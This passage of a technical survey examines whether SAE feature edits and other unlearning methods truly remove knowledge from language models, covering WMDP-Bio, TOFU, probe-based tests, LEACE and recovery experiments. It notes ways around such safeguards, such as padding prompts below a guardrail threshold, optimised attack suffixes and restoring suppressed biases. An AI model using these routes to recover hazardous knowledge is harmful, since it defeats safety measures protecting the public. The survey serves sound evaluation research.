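| No edit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 46% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 6% |

This is a large improvement in the trade-off, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the original model runs unchanged on any prompt below the threshold. The threshold applies to the share of active tokens, so padding could bring a prompt below it. Adding 950 tokens of unrelated text to a 50-token question with 20 active tokens would lower the share from 40% to 2%. WMDP-Bio presents each question alone, so it would not detect this gap.

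The two clamping methods lost a little MMLU accuracy, all of it in human ageing, the only one of the four subjects that touches on biology. They scored 100% on the other three. Side effects may well be larger in ordinary biology, which the test doesn't cover.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, provide the clearest sign that a low score need not involve removing anything about biology. Their most aggressive method uses ten biology features only as a detector. When one of them is active, the method sets one other feature, whose label relates to refusal, to −500 and leaves the biology features' values unchanged. On the full WMDP-Bio set, the base Gemma-2-2B model's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, lower than the 31.5% that RMU reached. The model also lost more than a tenth of its above-chance accuracy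 on MMLU.

Khoriaty and colleagues also attacked the edited models by adding optimised strings of text to the end of the prompt. Both the RMU model and their own produced gibberish, while the unedited model still wrote about biology under the same attack. A model that merely lacked a fact would be more likely to write a fluent wrong answer, so the gibberish suggests that both edits work by disrupting the model. The result is poor evidence that the edits are robust, because the attack was small and the researchers say its failure against RMU shows it was too weak or badly chosen.

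Even an instruction can lower the score. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) put a short, general instruction before each question and found that it did slightly better on WMDP-Bio than SSD, an unlearning method that changes weights. The instruction doesn't change any weights, so the lower score can only reflect a change in how the model uses its knowledge.

Newer weight-editing methods have pushed accuracy down to the level of guessing. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, until average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The methods' WMDP scores then differed by less than half a percentage point, but their MMLU accuracy ranged from 41.4% to 54.2%. One method might have removed far more knowledge than another and still have about the same WMDP score.

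### Forgetting invented authors

Nobody knows exactly what a model would score on real biology questions if it had never learned the material. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this problem by using fictional authors, so the model can have learned about them only from the questions and answers that researchers train it on. The researchers then try to make the model forget some of these authors.

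In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) used TOFU to test whether larger dictionaries allow more selective edits. They trained SAEs at every layer of three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries from 4K to 64K features. For each author to forget, they ranked features by how much more active they were on that author than on the others, and selected the top 50 to 500. They then shrank those features towards zero, multiplying the most specific one by about 0.02 and less specific ones by larger factors.

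They measured the result with the model's loss, which rises when it predicts text less well. Let $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$ be the increases in loss on the authors to forget and on those to keep. Selectivity is

$$S_{FR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ prevents division by zero. A value above 1 means that the edit did more harm to the authors it was meant to remove. These are the averages over all layers:

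| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Selectivity roughly doubled in Llama and fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps when it separates features for the two groups of authors, and that small models may have little to separate. The overlap between the features active on each group partly supports this. Among the 2,048 features most specific to an author, overlap fell by about half in GPT-2 Medium and Large and rose to nearly 100% in GPT-2 Small. Llama fits this explanation less well, because its overlap on this measure and its selectivity both rose between 4K and 16K.

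Another possible explanation is how they applied the edit. As they describe it, they replace the original activation with the SAE's output and do not add the reconstruction error back. Imperfect reconstruction would then raise the loss on both the forget and retain sets and pull selectivity, the ratio of the two increases, towards 1. Suppose the feature edit alone adds 0.6 to the loss on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set. If reconstruction adds another 0.5 to each, selectivity is 1.1/0.6, or about 1.8. If a better SAE adds only 0.1 to each, selectivity is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, although the feature edit has not changed. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better, so some of the rise may come from this. It would not explain why GPT-2 Small did not benefit.

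A ratio also doesn't show the size of an effect. Loss increases of 6 and 1 give a selectivity of 6, and increases of 0.006 and 0.001 give almost the same value. The formula doesn't compare the edited model with one that never learned about the authors, although TOFU makes that comparison possible. Hatua and colleagues write that their edits "should not be presented as certified deletion", because the information stays in the model and a change in loss doesn't rule out recovering it. The edit lasts only while the SAE remains inserted.

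Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that ordinary SAE features were poorly selective on TOFU, and that removing them harmed the authors to keep almost as much as those to forget. They trace part of the problem to the reconstruction objective. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

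where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$ and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. Large concepts therefore dominate training. In a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in the background text had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the forget text after removing the background. With a ratio like that, capturing an extra 0.3% of the background reduces the loss as much as capturing the whole of the target. This is a simplified account, as they say, but it helps to explain why an SAE can describe a model's activations well overall and still have no clean feature for one person.

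### The French feature

WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can pick out an answer, not whether it can write one. For a language, an intervention can affect one of these abilities without the other. For *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, researchers suppressed language-specific features in Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could then produce, understand and translate the language. Ablating one French-specific feature suppressed French production, but the model still understood French and its performance on MMLU stayed intact.

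The paper infers that the ability to understand French and the tendency to generate it are "mechanistically decoupled", and that feature edits in general change a model's output without changing its knowledge. It raises the question of whether edits to neurons, and perhaps even fine-tuning, work the same way.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can stop writing French and still understand it. It is weaker evidence that feature edits in general leave capabilities reachable, because the ablated feature may have been the wrong target. If that feature selects French as the output language, ablating it doesn't test whether an edit aimed at comprehension would remove comprehension.

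Other work makes this quite plausible. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one SAE feature at one layer of a Gemma model could switch its output to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French with up to 90% success, while largely preserving the meaning. In copying experiments on translation, Qian and Scherrer found that content is determined before the choice of a specific non-English language. They found the same layer for content in reading comprehension, where copying the vector from a run that answered correctly in one language into a run that failed in another gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17.

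The search for French-specific features may have excluded the ones that matter for comprehension. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* compared English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese and found that features shared across languages dominate the early layers of Gemma-2-2B. If a model understands French largely through shared features, a search for features unique to French will miss them. In biology, the retain threshold can also exclude shared features that matter.

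Alternatively, comprehension may just be harder to damage than production. People who know a little French can often read more than they can say, and a model with partly damaged French might likewise pass an easy comprehension test but fail to write a sentence. Finding an edit that removes comprehension but leaves production intact would strengthen the claim that the two abilities are separate.

A fairer test of the general claim that feature edits are shallow would choose features by their effect on comprehension. Researchers could ask questions in English about French passages, rank features by how much they contribute to the right answer, ablate the top ones, and use English passages as a control. If the model still understood French after a thorough search for these features, that would support the claim. If it lost French and kept English, the claim would be wrong. If it lost both, the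 two languages probably share the features involved, so ablating them to remove one language would damage the other.

### What a lower score cannot separate

A fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that something blocks the knowledge from reaching the output, or that the model can no longer handle multiple-choice questions on the topic. A simple model shows why the score cannot distinguish them. Let $k$ be the fraction of questions for which the edited model still has the answer, $e$ the fraction of those on which the answer gets through, and $m$ the fraction of those on which the model can still match the answer to a letter. If it guesses whenever any of these fails, its accuracy is

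$$A = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,k\,e\,m$$

The benchmark measures only the product. Dynamic SAE Guardrails scored 29.6%, which makes the product about 0.06, and very different models fit that figure:

| What happened | $k$ | $e$ | $m$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost the knowledge | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | About 30% |
| The edit blocks its expression | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | About 30% |
| The edit breaks multiple-choice answering | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | About 30% |

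MMLU is supposed to rule out the last case, but it does so only if the damage is general. Clamps that depend on biology features rarely act on a history question, so a model could lose the ability to choose between options whenever biology comes up and still score 99% on MMLU. A better check would use harmless biology questions that activate the same features and come with a passage stating the answer. The model would not need to remember anything, so wrong choices would point to a problem with answering. Counting how often the model picks each letter takes even less work and would catch a habit such as RMU's preference for A.

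A multiple-choice score cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge or is only blocked from expressing it. Zehavi and colleagues make the same point about unlearning methods that change weights, and *Suppression or Deletion* proposes testing whether researchers can restore the suppressed features inside the model. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to try to recover the answers, either by changing other parts of the activations while the clamp stays on or by training the model further.

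## Checking what a trained classifier can still read

Probes avoid some weaknesses of multiple-choice scores because they work directly on the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If a probe can identify biographies of nurses before an edit but not afterwards, the edit has changed how the model represents nurses at the probed layer. Two of the SAEBench tests work this way. Their value as evidence of removal depends on how much a linear probe can detect and on whether anyone trains a new probe after the edit.

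### SHIFT, the method behind both tests

Both tests come from SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 to stop a classifier from relying on a cue it should ignore. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by using profession, gender or both. A balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, then revealed which one it used. The method has four steps:

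1. Train a linear classifier on the model's activations for the skewed training set.
2. Find the SAE features that contribute most to its answers.
3. Have a person inspect text on which each feature is active and decide whether the feature is relevant to profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same skewed set.

Marks and colleagues found 67 features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and judged 55 of them irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The gender columns count "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so they measure how closely the classifier's answers follow gender.

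| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data, no ablation | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. The classifier in the last row also scores close to 50% on gender, although no features were ablated and the activations still contain everything the model represents about gender. A gender score near 50% therefore shows that a classifier doesn't use gender, but the activations may still contain it.

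The retrained classifier is slightly better evidence. Gender predicts profession perfectly in the skewed set, so the classifier could have learned to use gender again, but it mostly did not. However, information about profession was equally predictive, so the classifier could do as well without using any faint traces of gender that remained. A direct test would train a new probe to predict gender from the ablated activations.

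The dataset may also make the task easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique based on the Pythia-70M experiments, attributes the method's success to features for individual tokens, and its reliance on them mainly to the dataset. If a few words such as "she" carry most of the gender signal, removing it is much easier than removing a concept that a model infers from many weak hints.

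### Spurious Correlation Removal

SHIFT depends on a person's judgement of each feature, which makes it slow to apply to hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They first used a language model as the judge, but scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, and the SAEBench version leaves it out. The test has five steps:

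1. Train a biased probe for profession on a skewed set, as in SHIFT.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, the spurious attribute.
3. Score every SAE feature by its contribution to the gender probe.
4. Set the $N$ highest-scoring features to zero, add the reconstruction error back, and give the result to the biased probe without retraining it.
5. Measure how accurately the biased probe now predicts profession on a balanced set.

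For step 3, let $d$ be the feature's direction, $w$ the weights of the gender probe, and $\bar{z}_1$ and $\bar{z}_0$ the feature's average activations on biographies of women and of men. The score is

$$I = (d \cdot w)\,(\bar{z}_1 - \bar{z}_0)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the feature pushes the probe towards an answer, and the second measures how much more active the feature is for one gender. A feature that is equally active on all biographies scores zero, even if it pushes the probe strongly. SCR ranks features by the absolute value of $I$.

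The final score compares the biased probe's accuracy before ablation ($A_{\text{base}}$) and after it ($A_{\text{abl}}$) with that of a probe trained directly on the intended concept ($A_{\text{oracle}}$):

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If the biased probe's accuracy starts at 60%, rises to 81% after ablation and could have reached 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews. For the reviews, the spurious attribute is whether the reviewer liked the product.

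### Targeted Probe Perturbation

The same 2024 paper introduced Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which needs only one label per text, whereas SCR needs two. Researchers take several related classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, and train a separate yes-or-no probe for each. For each class in turn, they set the features that contribute most to its probe to zero and measure how much accuracy every probe loses.

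Let $A_j$ be the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of class $i$'s features. If $D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$ is the drop, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,D_{i,j} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,D_{i,j}$$

Suppose the drops, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Features ablated | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
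|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Architect | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| Dentist | 1 | 2 | 36 |

The intended probes lose 30 points on average and the others lose 3, so the score is 0.27. An ablation that damaged all the probes equally would score zero.

Both tests use probes that researchers trained before the ablation, so a drop in accuracy may not mean the information is gone. Suppose a concept adds 2 to one coordinate of the activation and 0.5 to another, and a probe outputs yes if the two coordinates sum to more than 1.25. If an ablation sets the larger coordinate to zero, the sum never exceeds 0.5, so the probe always outputs no and its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 50%. A new probe that outputs yes whenever the smaller coordinate exceeds 0.25 would still classify every example correctly. Researchers can also keep the old probe and the ablation in place and search for a change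 to the activation along other directions that restores the probe's original output.

### An audit of the scores

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later examined the reliability of six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) and recommended that researchers stop using two of them, SCR and TPP.

#### Repeating the test on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs is noise in the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, two SAEs with one run each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

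| Test | Features ablated | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With ten ablated features, the smallest reliable difference in TPP score is larger than the score itself. More runs would reduce the noise but would not help if the test measured the wrong thing.

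#### Data with known directions

To check that, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 features. Chanin could then measure how well each SAE had recovered the true directions, by matching its features to them and averaging the cosine similarities. A good test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measure does.

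With ten features ablated, SCR's rank correlation with true quality was fairly high, at +0.65 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). With 500, it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP had almost no correlation (−0.03) with ten features and a moderate one (+0.60) with 500. Its correlation was even higher, at +0.71, when the classes depended on rare directions that the SAEs were too small to represent individually, which should not happen in a test of how well an SAE isolates its features.

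Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand from the true directions and activations. With ten features ablated, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one or two features for the spurious attribute. Ablating ten would then also remove several others that the probe may need for its proper task, and ablating 500 would make the problem worse.

#### Scores that fall during training

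An SAE should improve with training, at least on average. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B activations for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 ablated features, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at the standard setting of ten features. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

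In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite. Average scores on both tests rose during training, and SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first tenth. The two results need not conflict, since the earlier experiment ablated up to 50 features, used a later layer, and trained its SAEs for only about 200 million tokens. If a score can rise or fall with training depending on such choices, a higher score alone is weak evidence of quality.

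#### What the audit changes

The audit weakens any claim that a higher SCR or TPP score shows that one SAE isolates a concept better than another. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR scores fell in most types of SAE as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries may isolate concepts less well, since they also had more absorption, but the drop in SCR scores adds little evidence for this.

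The tests can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, even though they rank working SAEs badly. Chanin shuffled the directions within an SAE, so that each feature was still active when it should be but had the wrong direction. With ten features ablated, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004.

The audit also does not cast doubt on accuracies that researchers report directly. In the SHIFT experiment, the Pythia classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, a measurement that does not depend on the SAE's SCR score. A noisy score is weak evidence that a concept survived ablation, and equally weak evidence that it was removed.

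Chanin left out the SAEBench unlearning score because it requires chat models, while the other measures use base models (models without chat training). These findings therefore don't apply to the results on hazardous biology questions, which have their own weaknesses.

### What a failed linear probe proves

Training a new probe after the edit improves on SCR and TPP. Even if that probe also fails, the concept may still be present in a form that its training missed. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, rules this out for linear probes by choosing an edit that prevents any of them from detecting the concept.

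Let $X$ be the activation, $Z$ a yes-or-no label for the concept (1 or 0) and $X'$ the edited activation. LEACE makes the covariance between $X'$ and $Z$ zero, which means that the average edited activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. The simplest version assumes that the label of every input is known:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activation and label, and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is one divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, their product is the difference between the two group averages. Suppose activations average (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, and the groups are equally common. The formula subtracts (1, 0) from every activation in the first group and adds (1, 0) to every activation in the second. Both groups then average (2, 1).

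The standard version needs labels only for a sample of inputs. It uses that sample to compute one edit, which it applies unchanged to all later inputs. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), this edit makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any edit of its type that achieves the guarantee. For a yes-or-no concept, it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes at most one direction.

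#### Why the guarantee holds

Take any linear score $w \cdot X' + b$ and any convex loss $\ell$, a category that includes the losses researchers normally use to train linear probes. The average of a convex function is never lower than the function's value at the average. Since both groups have the same average activation $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot X' + b,\; Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot \mu + b,\; Z)\big]$$

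The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores the activation and gives every input the same score. No linear probe can do better, whatever its weights, which is a much stronger result than the failure of one probe.

#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose one coordinate is 0 when the concept is absent and either +1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. The coordinate's average is zero in both cases, so LEACE removes nothing. A linear probe cannot do better than a constant prediction, but checking whether the coordinate is nonzero identifies the concept every time. An earlier method, RLACE, has the same limit. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as training an edit against a linear predictor that tries to recover the concept.

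This is a serious gap for a language model because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. A later MLP could use information that no linear probe can find at the edited layer.

Even for linear scores, the guarantee concerns average loss and not every measure of success. A common alternative is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take a random input that contains the concept, $x^+$, and a random one that does not, $x^-$. AUROC is the probability that the first gets the higher score $s$, with ties counting as half:

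$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, 1 means it is perfect, and 0 means it is perfectly reversed. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by 17 does not change the value.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance when the averages with and without the concept are equal. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the coordinate is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but using the coordinate as the score gives an AUROC of 0.9. A linear probe trained with a convex loss would not find this score.

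### A network with known contents

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, published in September 2026, tested edits and probes on networks small enough to trace exactly how each part of the input contributed to the activations. Each input lists the strengths of 16 attributes. An attribute is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and then has a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ of four numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

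$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Sixteen attributes share four dimensions, so many of their directions must overlap. Samanta and colleagues first trained a network to reconstruct its inputs, then trained it to suppress one attribute, B, by penalizing B's output. They also tracked a second attribute, A, which the network was supposed to keep. In the main experiments, they held the encoder $E$ fixed during suppression, deliberately keeping B in the hidden vector so they could study what happened at the output.

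#### The cost of separating overlapping directions

Suppose that A and B lie along unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with cosine similarity $\rho$. A linear edit $P$ that keeps A intact and removes B must satisfy $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. Now write $u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$, where $s$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. Applying $P$ to both sides gives

$$u = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert Ps \rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

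The edit therefore has to stretch everything along $s$ by at least this factor, including any noise or other attributes. Removing everything along $v$ avoids the stretching but shrinks A.

| Cosine similarity of A and B | Length of A left by simple removal | Stretching needed to keep A intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 |

If A and B lie along the same line, no linear edit can keep one and remove the other. In 30 networks where they pointed in exactly opposite directions, LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the squared error for A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which does not cover preserving every other attribute. Training the network to suppress B's output left the hidden vector unchanged. It reduced the AUROC to 0.504 without changing the error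 for A, so it was the better method judged by the outputs alone.

#### Restoring one number

B's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_B + b_B)$, where $s_B$ is a weighted sum of the hidden vector and $b_B$ is a constant bias. After suppression, $s_B + b_B$ was below zero on nearly all inputs, so the output was zero. But B still raised $s_B$ in all 100 networks of a larger group in which A and B pointed in opposite directions.

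Samanta and colleagues replaced only $b_B$ with a value saved before suppression, which raised average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold chosen to give about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The recovery was partial, and the restored outputs still gave a poor estimate of B's strength.

The saved value came from an earlier version of the network, which an outsider might not have, but the saved value may not be necessary. Changing the bias never changes the order of the sums, so raising it far enough would expose the complete ranking, although the outputs would be the wrong size.

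Recovery also depended on the network. In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, suppression reduced AUROC from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.658. When Samanta and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative that does not cut negative values to zero, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller, but AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. Someone who measured only the size of the output would have thought B was nearly gone.

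#### Why inputs without the target matter

Raising an output is not the same as recovering a detector. To demonstrate this, Samanta and colleagues tried replacing the ReLU on B's output with an absolute value, so that −0.5 becomes 0.5 instead of 0. Suppose that B adds its strength to the sum, A subtracts its own, and the bias after suppression is −1. For attributes with strength 0.5, the outputs are:

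| Input | Sum plus bias | Suppressed output | Absolute value | Bias restored to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The absolute value makes the network's output for B highest when only A is present. In the 100 networks, this change reduced the squared error on inputs containing B from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as much as restoring the bias, which reduced it to 0.223. On inputs without B, however, the error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.0014 with the restored bias. With the absolute value, AUROC across all inputs was 0.159, far worse than chance.

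Attempts to recover knowledge from a language model need a similar check. If a change to the activations made the model choose option C on every question, the model would get some answers right without regaining any knowledge of biology.

#### Linear and tree-based probes after further training

When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder change during suppression, restoring the bias no longer worked (AUROC 0.501). The length of B's direction in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. They then trained new linear probes and gradient-boosted decision trees on the hidden vector. A tree applies a series of thresholds to the hidden values, so it can detect patterns that no single linear boundary would separate. They also tested the trees after adding random noise equal to 10% of the hidden vector's typical size before suppression.

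| Training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, encoder fixed | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Suppression, encoder free | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Further training on the other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B never present | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

In the two middle rows, linear probes are at chance, but the trees still detect B with an AUROC of about 0.72. A researcher with only a linear probe would have concluded that B was gone. But a probe's success doesn't mean the network can easily use the information, since restoring the bias achieved nothing with the encoder free.

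The last row shows that a linear probe can also get worse when the target's signal has not changed. B's direction kept exactly the same length, but the linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.702. Further training had changed how the encoder represented the other attributes, which probably made B harder to separate from them.

The last two rows also explain why B faded. B's own output played no part in this training, and B's direction shrank only if B appeared in the inputs. Because B is independent of the other attributes, it can't help to predict them, and any trace of it in the hidden vector just disturbs their outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues prove that the reconstruction loss for the other outputs is

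$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\mathsf T} H v$$

where $v$ is now B's full contribution to the hidden vector, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength, $n$ is the number of outputs and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the parts of $v$ that disturb other outputs and has no reason to touch the rest.

In language models, the knowledge developers want to remove is rarely independent of what they want to keep. Virology overlaps with ordinary biology, so training on ordinary biology might preserve some knowledge of virology. Samanta and colleagues note that their result does not cover correlated attributes, because reconstruction can then reward keeping part of the target.

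The trees' score of 0.72 may be partly due to the artificial setting. In about 21% of inputs ($0.9^{15}$), none of the other 15 attributes is present. The hidden vector is then exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and a threshold can detect even a tiny difference. A probe that recognised only these cases and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.79)^2$, or 0.69. This would also explain why a little noise brought the trees down to chance. Language models process many features at once, and their activations are almost never exactly zero, so such a faint trace would probably be much harder to find in them. *Suppression or Deletion* applies restoration tests to image classifiers, but Samanta and colleagues say their work does not establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

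## Editing a known circuit: indirect object identification

Samanta and colleagues built their small networks, so they knew what the networks contained. Nobody knows this about a language model, but researchers have traced most of the mechanism behind one narrow skill, indirect object identification (IOI), in one small model. They can therefore compare the actual effect of a feature edit with its expected effect.

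Indirect object identification is the task of predicting the next word of a sentence in which one of two names appears twice. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in this example, which is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

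In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured this score for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model rated the right name as more probable in 99.3% of sentences but gave it an average probability of only 49%, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names.

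### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together produce a behaviour. To find this one, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They took each attention head's direct contribution to the logits, replaced it with the contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They then looked in the same way for earlier heads that influenced the important ones. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which carry out three main steps:

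1. **Detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same information by another route, with the help of previous token heads, which record at each position what the previous word was.
2. **Suppress attention to it.** At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on what the earlier heads wrote there. This steers later heads away from "John".
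3. **Copy the other name.** Name mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The circuit also contains two negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup name mover heads, which take over the copying when the main name mover heads are ablated.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Neither signal erases "John" from the model's activations. Reversing the position signal could make the model answer "John" while leaving its ability to copy names intact.

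### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For any part $X$ of the model, let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside $X$. They computed the means for the ablation from sentences with three different names, because a name repeats in every ordinary IOI sentence and means from those would have preserved this useful clue.

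- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the two stay close when the same heads are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$.
- **Minimality:** every head $v$ in the circuit matters in some setting, so there is a subset $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

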